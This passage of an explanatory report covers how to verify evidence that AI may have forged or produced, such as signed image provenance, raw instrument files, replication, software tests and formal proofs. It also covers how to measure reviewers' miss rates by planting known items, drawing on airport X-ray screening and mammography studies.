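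People have legitimate reasons to edit images, so the record has to remain usable after cropping or a change in brightness. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for this, known to users as Content Credentials. When someone crops a signed photograph, the editing program creates a new record that lists the change, contains the new file's hash and refers to the earlier record. The program then signs the new record with its own key. A recipient can follow the chain of records back to the capture, and altering any record later breaks the chain. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, also allows a scanner to sign the image and chosen details, such as the patient's identity.

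A valid signature removes the need to judge by eye whether an image came from the instrument, unless someone has stolen the private key and can sign any file. It doesn't establish that the image supports the claim. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen that shows a fake, a scanner will sign a scan filed under the wrong patient's name, and a genuine blot may come from the wrong sample.

Some AI image generators add a hidden watermark or a signed label that identifies their output. As Tan and colleagues point out, generators that people run on their own computers can leave the mark out, and a second program can remove a watermark by slightly repainting the picture. Signatures on genuine images are harder to get around, because a forger would have to produce a valid signature from a device the forger doesn't control, such as a hospital scanner.

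How much a missing signature means therefore depends on how many genuine files have one. Suppose 2% of submitted images are fake, and 1% of the fakes have a valid signature because someone photographed a screen:

| Genuine images with a signature | Chance that a signed image is fake | Chance that an unsigned image is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04% | 4% |
| 95% | 0.02% | 29% |

An unsigned image is barely more suspicious than average when only half of genuine images are signed, but once nearly all are signed, a journal has reason to ask why a signature is missing. Journals can speed up the adoption of signing by requiring signatures from laboratories whose instruments support them.

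### Raw data and replication

Few laboratory instruments sign their output today, but most produce a raw file that contains far more information than the published figure. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* argues that such files are hard to fake. A published X-ray diffraction pattern may be only two columns of numbers, which AI can fabricate in minutes. A raw file from a large facility also records the beam energy, the detector's calibration, other component settings and the time. A forger would have to make these details agree with one another and with the instrument's state on that date.

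The argument is plausible, but it hasn't been tested by having someone try to forge raw files and experts try to catch the forgeries. Simpler files offer less protection. For example, .xrdml, a common format for laboratory diffractometers, is structured text that any text editor can open. An AI agent with several genuine files from the same instrument might learn to produce consistent settings. A signature on the raw file would prevent that kind of forgery, so raw files and signatures work well together.

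Experts can judge a result better when they have the raw data, because they can check more. They can recalculate the result, look for impossible combinations of settings or compare the full blot with the cropped one. These checks help catch honest mistakes as well as fraud. When 61 laboratories calculated surface areas from the same 18 sets of measurements, the highest answer for one material was more than five times the lowest. The data were authentic, so checking their origin would not have flagged any of the answers. Only someone who could repeat the calculation could hope to find out why the answers differed.

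Journals could ask for these files in a standard arrangement. Davydiuk and colleagues, who ran the nanomaterials survey, proposed one folder per manuscript, with a subfolder for each figure containing its original instrument files. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* recommends that journals require such deposits. The deposits help only if someone opens the files, and AI critics that read authors' code may be better able to do this than busy referees.

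Replication is a stronger check because it produces new evidence. If an independent laboratory makes the same material and measures the same property, the authenticity of the original image matters much less. *Organic Syntheses*, a chemistry journal that has every procedure repeated before publication, rejected 7.5% of submissions from 2010 to 2016 because the results were not reproducible. Such checks are rare elsewhere. Among reported metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, 89% had no independent replication within 5 to 11 years of publication. A failed attempt can be the replicator's fault, so experts still have to judge why two results disagree.

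### What running a program settles

Software is easier to check than most evidence because a reviewer can run it. A test runs the program on an input and compares the output with the expected answer. This shows what the program does with that input, regardless of how convincing the code looks.

Passing many random tests also puts a likely upper limit on how often the program fails. If a share p of inputs causes a failure, the chance that n random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, a reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than one input in 1,000 causes a failure. That holds only if the tests resemble the inputs the program will receive in use, so it doesn't apply when an attacker deliberately looks for untested inputs.

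Someone also has to decide what answers the tests should expect, and a model now often writes both the tests and the code. Suppose orders over $100 should get a discount, but the model writes both the code and the tests for orders of $100 or more. The tests will pass, and a customer who spends exactly $100 will pay too little. An expert with limited time can use it well by reading the tests before the code, because the tests show what the author thought the program should do.

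### What a proof checker settles

A formal proof covers every case that its statement describes. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes the statement and each step of the argument in a precise notation. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident the prose sounded. A dropped assumption or a wrong sign in the argument makes the check fail.

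Once a proof checker accepts a formal proof, the expert no longer has to judge whether the argument is valid or search a long proof for one bad line, apart from the remote risk of a fault in the checker. The expert must still judge whether the formal statement expresses what people meant, and whether the definitions and assumptions are right.

A formal statement can look right but be far too weak. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

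Readers can also misread notation. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0. An author who writes "a − b = 0" to mean that a and b are equal has only stated that a is no larger than b. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because anything follows from them, so Lean would accept a correct proof of a theorem that applies to nothing.

Checking the statement usually takes much less work than checking the proof, but it requires expertise in both the subject and the formal language, and few referees have both. Referees can test a statement by trying simple cases, checking that the assumptions can all hold at once, and confirming that it excludes known counterexamples to versions with weaker assumptions. AI can help by translating the formal statement back into ordinary language, though a model that misinterpreted the original could repeat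 the error.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* proposes a partly formal way to check proofs written in ordinary language. An AI model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each module separately. In one Olympiad proof, an early lemma showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. The proof later used this lemma as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but not the later claim. The mismatch is easy to see when the premise is written beside the conclusion.

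The method still relies on a language model's judgment, and a language model can accept an invalid step in a way that Lean's kernel can't. The rewriting may also change the argument, so that the model checks a different proof. Repeating the process several times and rejecting a proof if any run finds an error catches more flawed proofs, but also rejects more correct ones. The modules could also help human referees by showing exactly what each step assumes.

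### Formal proofs for ordinary software

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software projects. Proving that the core of the seL4 operating system met its specification took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first found and fixed bugs that would have made the property false.

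How much a proof guarantees depends on the exact wording of the claim. One of the results is a proof about test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with an open design. It shows that these programs, running as a single thread, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is far stronger than passing millions of tests, since it covers every input within the limit. It doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that run several threads at once. It also doesn't show that the library calculates the right answers, because a program can return a wrong result without any memory error.

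An expert who reviews such a proof should therefore spend their time checking its conditions, such as whether the application uses several threads, whether an attacker could send a larger input, and whether the test program calls the library in the same way as the real product. Answering these questions requires information about how people will use the software, which the proof checker does not have.

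The patches need review too. A patch that removes a memory error may also change how the library behaves for existing users, and the security proof would still pass. Ordinary tests can catch some of these changes, and a human maintainer may know which behavior users depend on.

Formal proof can do much less for a medical scan or a western blot. It cannot show that the image matches the patient or sample, so verification has to rely on signed records, raw data and repeated measurement. An AI-written paper may need a proof checker for its theorem, tests for its code, raw files for its figures, and a specialist to decide whether the results together support the conclusion.

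## Testing a review panel and estimating what it will miss

Published studies give an organization only a rough idea of how much its own reviewers miss, because its reviewers and material differ from those in the studies. It can get a better estimate by slipping items it already knows to be sound or flawed into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they flag. Airports have long done this with X-ray images of luggage, and researchers have tried it in a breast-screening clinic.

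### How to run the test

1. Define the target. Decide whether reviewers will judge origin or correctness, and how serious a flaw must be to count.
2. Collect items of known status. For an origin test, make the fakes with generators that people use now, and take genuine items from a source with reliable records. For a correctness test, use errors that people found in earlier work, add some that specialists insert, and have other specialists check the sound items.
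3. Hide the items in normal work, in the usual format, so that targets are about as common as they really are.
4. Ask for graded verdicts and for the location of any error.
5. Calculate each reviewer's hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c, with margins of error.
6. Withdraw the planted items before anyone relies on them, and repeat the test with new items when generators change.

The planted items should include some that are known to be sound, because nobody knows for certain which of the ordinary items are. When flaws are rare, the ordinary workload also provides a second estimate of the false-alarm rate with little extra work. If 2% of items are flawed and a reviewer flags 8.4% of all items, the false-alarm rate must be between 6.5% (if the reviewer caught every flaw) and 8.6% (if the reviewer caught none).

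### Planted threats at airports

The airport system, threat image projection (TIP), adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. In the EU, screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level must take more training.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. To do so, they split each screener's planted threats into two random halves and checked how well hit rates in one half predicted those in the other.

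On average, each screener had to see 125 planted threats for a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.8, which is safer when a score can send someone for retraining, took 214, and 0.9 took 481. These numbers follow the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has

new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 requires a k of 1.71, and 1.71 × 125 is 214.

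The number of planted images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years. The average hit rate had risen, so the screeners' scores bunched near the top. The screeners may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognize the stored images. A review panel that reused its planted items would face the same uncertainty.

The scores did predict performance outside the test. X-ray screeners found 79% of the real prohibited items that people tried to get past them in about 1,200 covert tests. The odds of finding the item rose by nearly half with each standard deviation of a screener's TIP hit rate. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. An airport can therefore use TIP to compare screeners, but not to predict how many real threats they will catch.

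TIP also did not measure false alarms. The system counted rejected bags, but many contained a large bottle of liquid or electronics that the passenger should have taken out. A high hit rate may therefore mean only that a screener is quick to reject bags.

### Unrealistic items

Planted items can be easier to find than real ones because they look wrong or because the tester hides them badly. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with artificially inserted threats, and 34% were rated unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, while others lay at an odd angle or in a place where no attacker would put them. The share rated unrealistic was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags.

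In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search these images. They estimated that odd angles raised the hit rate by 6.5 percentage points in the images that had them, but only about one image in six did, so the overall increase was about 1 point. Easy hiding places mattered more, since excluding the images of sparsely filled bags and trays lowered the hit rate by about 10 points. Someone planting errors in papers should likewise care more about putting them where real errors would occur than about matching the author's style.

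### How planted items change the reviewers

Planting items can also make reviewers better at finding real targets. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, the students found more of the ordinary targets. In one experiment, the hit rate rose from 69% to 74%. Feedback on the extra displays helped, but the hit rate rose even without it.

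The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When every planted target was the same letter, students became no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. A journal that planted only duplicated western blots might therefore make its referees better at spotting duplication but not altered bands.

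The effect would probably be smaller for expert panels. In the first experiment, the extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, a much bigger change than planting a few flawed papers would make. False alarms were also too rare for Becker and colleagues to calculate d′ or c. However, they cite research in which airports that had adopted TIP detected more threats than airports that had not.

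Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who learn immediately that an alarm did not involve a planted threat may assume the bag is safe. A panel can avoid this risk by giving feedback only after reviewers have submitted their final verdicts.

### Hidden cases and open tests in breast screening

Evans and colleagues had to hide their 100 mammograms without endangering patients or alerting the radiologists. All 14 radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted. Each planted case had a fictitious name and number and a plausible history, and the researchers blocked any official report on it. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal finding. None reported recognizing one before then.

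Evans and colleagues suggest using the method for routine quality checks, but hiding 100 cases took nine months, and each radiologist saw only three or four of the cancers. A radiologist who found all four could still have a true hit rate as low as 51%. The researchers also couldn't control which radiologist read which case, so they treated the whole group as a single reader.

An open test is quicker. Everyone who reads breast-screening images in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that provides 60 cases twice a year, with far more cancers among them than in normal screening (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*). *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance* (Chen and James, 2020) found that readers with unusually poor PERFORMS scores detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in real screening, compared with 7.9 for other readers.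 An open test can therefore identify weak readers, but it can't measure how many cancers they miss when cancer is rare.

PERFORMS has also tried to reduce false alarms with an optional set of cases about features that don't need further tests. Readers who completed this set correctly cleared 83.3% of cases in the regular round before it and 88.0% in the round after. The readers may have improved, or the second round may have had easier cases. Comparing their change with that of readers who skipped the set would help to settle this.

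*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* linked the test results of 41 readers to changes in how many cancers they found at work. Readers with higher hit rates on the test tended to have larger increases (correlation 0.69), but so did readers with more false alarms (correlation with specificity −0.53). A lower threshold for recall would produce both patterns, so some of the improvement may have come from recalling more women.

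### How many planted items are enough

If a reviewer flags 30 of 40 planted targets, the measured hit rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%. The Wilson formula, which works well for small samples, gives this interval. For a measured rate p and n targets, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. More targets narrow the interval slowly, while the workload needed to hide them grows quickly:

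| Planted targets | Targets flagged | 95% interval | Total items if targets make up 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% | 1,000 |
| 40 | 30 | 60% to 86% | 2,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 66% to 82% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 300 | 71% to 79% | 20,000 |

The uncertainty in d′ comes from both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. For a rate p measured on n items, the variance of the z value is roughly p(1 − p)/(nφ²), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The variance of d′ is the sum of the variances of the two z values. A reviewer who flags 30 of 40 flawed items and 4 of 40 sound ones has a d′ of 1.96, with an interval from about 1.3 to 2.6, which includes both mediocre and very good reviewers.

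Few referees will ever read 2,000 papers. An organization can instead measure d′ in an open test with many targets and take the false-alarm rate from ordinary work. The expected hit rate at work is then

hit rate = Φ[d′ + z(false-alarm rate)]

If reviewers have a d′ of 1.3 in the test and a false-alarm rate of 7.6% at work, their estimated hit rate at work is about 45%. This estimate assumes that d′ is the same in both settings. It was roughly the same in most experiments on rare targets, but it may differ if reviewers concentrate harder during a test. Hiding a few test items in the regular work can reveal a large difference.

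### Results that hold for other readers and other items

A large number of judgments can give false confidence if they come from only a few people. The four radiologists tested by Wang and colleagues made 1,280 judgments of fakes that an OpenAI model had produced from real scans, and recognized the fake in 30.2% of them. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval would be 28% to 33%. But the radiologists' individual rates were 41%, 30%, 46% and 5%, and treating them as a sample of four from the profession widens the interval to about 1% to 59%.

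Having few items causes a similar problem, as with the single AI-generated picture of vitiligo that fooled all three specialists. Kamali and colleagues guarded against this by plotting the change in accuracy for each image and checking that a few unusual pictures had not produced the overall gain.

The variance of an average hit rate has three parts:

variance = (reader variance / readers) + (item variance / items) + (remaining variance / judgments)

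The table gives the margin of error for an average hit rate of 45% when every reader judges every item. It assumes that true hit rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across readers and 20 across items.

| | 40 flawed items | 400 flawed items |
|---|---|---|
| 5 readers | ±12 points | ±9 points |
| 50 readers | ±7 points | ±3 points |

A researcher who wants to describe radiologists in general needs many readers and many items. With only five readers, using ten times as many items barely helps, because the readers still differ. A hospital that wants to know about its own five radiologists has already included all of them, so it mainly needs more items.

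### Faults to check for

The same faults can spoil an organization's own test and a published study.

| Fault | Likely effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers know when the test is happening | They look for signs they would normally ignore, which raises the hit rate | Get consent in advance, but keep the dates and items secret |
| Targets are far too common | The threshold may shift, and far more flags are right than in normal work | Plant at the real rate, or use the test only to estimate d′ |
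| Someone hand-picks the items | The best forgeries make reviewers look worse, while obvious ones make them look better | Fix the selection rule first and report how many items it excluded |
| Too few items or readers | One unusual picture or person can decide the result | Use several generators, and report results by item and by reader |
| Reduced image quality | Cropping and compression can hide signs of AI or create false ones | Show the original file in the usual software |
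| Different handling of planted items | Reviewers recognize the format instead of the flaw | Give all items the same file type, size and paperwork |

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Besides the high share of synthetic images, the study used X-rays from only one hospital, cropped to squares instead of shown in the format radiologists normally use. The real X-rays were originally JPEG files, while the models produced PNG files. Radiologists probably couldn't see that difference, but detection software might learn to use it.

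Hand-picking the planted items can suit a test of fraud detection, since forgers also choose their best attempts. The library of planted items should be large and resemble the real targets, as *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommended for airports.

### Why real errors may be harder to find

Someone who plants an error has to think of it first, so planted errors tend to be ones people already know to look for. Errors in finished work have also survived the author's own checks, which remove the easy-to-find ones first.

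Suppose half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and a reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the hit rate is 55%. Now suppose an AI system corrects its own papers before submitting them and is as good at finding each kind of error as the reviewer. Out of 100 original errors, 5 easy and 40 hard ones remain. The reviewer catches 4.5 of the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones, a hit rate of 28%. This is about half the rate in the test, even though the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

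An organization can estimate the real hit rate more accurately by planting errors that an AI critic missed, or by using early versions of papers whose authors later found a mistake. These tests still leave out errors that nobody has found, so the measured hit rate is more likely to be too high than too low, provided the planted errors are no harder to find than real ones.

### What one reviewer would miss in 1,000 items

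In this example, a reviewer checks 1,000 items, of which 2% are flawed. The reviewer has a hit rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, the rates at which Wang's radiologists flagged synthetic and real X-rays, respectively. Because the radiologists were judging the X-rays' origin, these rates are only an illustration, not an estimate of how well experts find errors.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
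|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Sound | 74 | 906 | 980 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

About one in nine flagged items is flawed. The share of flawed items falls from 2% before review to 1.2% among those that pass, so most of the risk remains. Even if the rates are exactly right, the number of flaws caught will vary by chance between about 5 and 13 from batch to batch.

A panel can do better by averaging its members' graded ratings. The reviewer's d′ is 1.31. By the pooling formula, three such reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.3 together reach a d′ of about 1.79. If the panel keeps the false-alarm rate at 7.6%, its hit rate rises to 64%.

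Another option is to recheck every item the first reviewer flags, for instance by comparing it with the original instrument file. Assume this second check confirms the flaw in 90% of the flawed items it receives and wrongly reports one in 5% of the sound ones.

| Arrangement | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Sound items rejected | Items for second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 9 | 11 | 74 | 0 |
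| Panel of three, ratings averaged | 13 | 7 | 74 | 0 |
| One reviewer, then second check | 8 | 12 | 4 | 83 |
| One reviewer who flags more readily, then second check | 13 | 7 | 13 | 266 |

A second check of flagged items removes nearly all the false alarms, but it can't recover a flaw that the first reviewer passed. It is most useful when it lets the first reviewer flag items more readily. In the last row, the reviewer's threshold is at the midpoint, which raises the hit rate to 74% and the false-alarm rate to 26% before the second check. This arrangement catches as many flaws as the panel and rejects far fewer sound items, but someone has to check 266 items in more detail.

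### Trying again after a rejection

A rejected paper or image can go to another journal or insurer. If each review passes a flawed item with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n reviews passes it is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a hit rate of 45%, m is 55%. A flawed item then has an 80% chance of being accepted within two attempts, 91% within three and 98% within five. If every author tries up to five times, almost 2% of the accepted items will be flawed, about the same share as among the submissions, because sound items nearly always get through as well. The reviews would delay flawed work but keep out very little of it.

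Real reviews are not independent, because some flaws are obvious to almost everyone and others are hard for almost anyone to spot. If half of the flawed items pass 90% of reviews and the other half pass 20%, the average pass rate is still 55%, but only 84% of the items get through at least one of five reviews. In the extreme case where every reviewer reaches the same verdict on a given item, the figure stays at 55% however many reviews there are.

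For some images, repeated attempts to get a fake past reviewers could work almost as well as the formula for independent reviews predicts. Wang and colleagues found that radiologists judging whether fakes made from real scans were synthetic agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). A fake that one radiologist rejected therefore had a good chance of passing with another.

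Authors can also change the item between attempts. If a mathematician repairs the step that a referee rejected, the later acceptance is correct. A forger can use a referee's report to remove the detail that exposed the forgery, which makes the next reviewer more likely to miss it than the first was. Journals can limit this by asking for earlier referee reports and sharing records of rejected figures, so that the next reviewer knows about the earlier objection.
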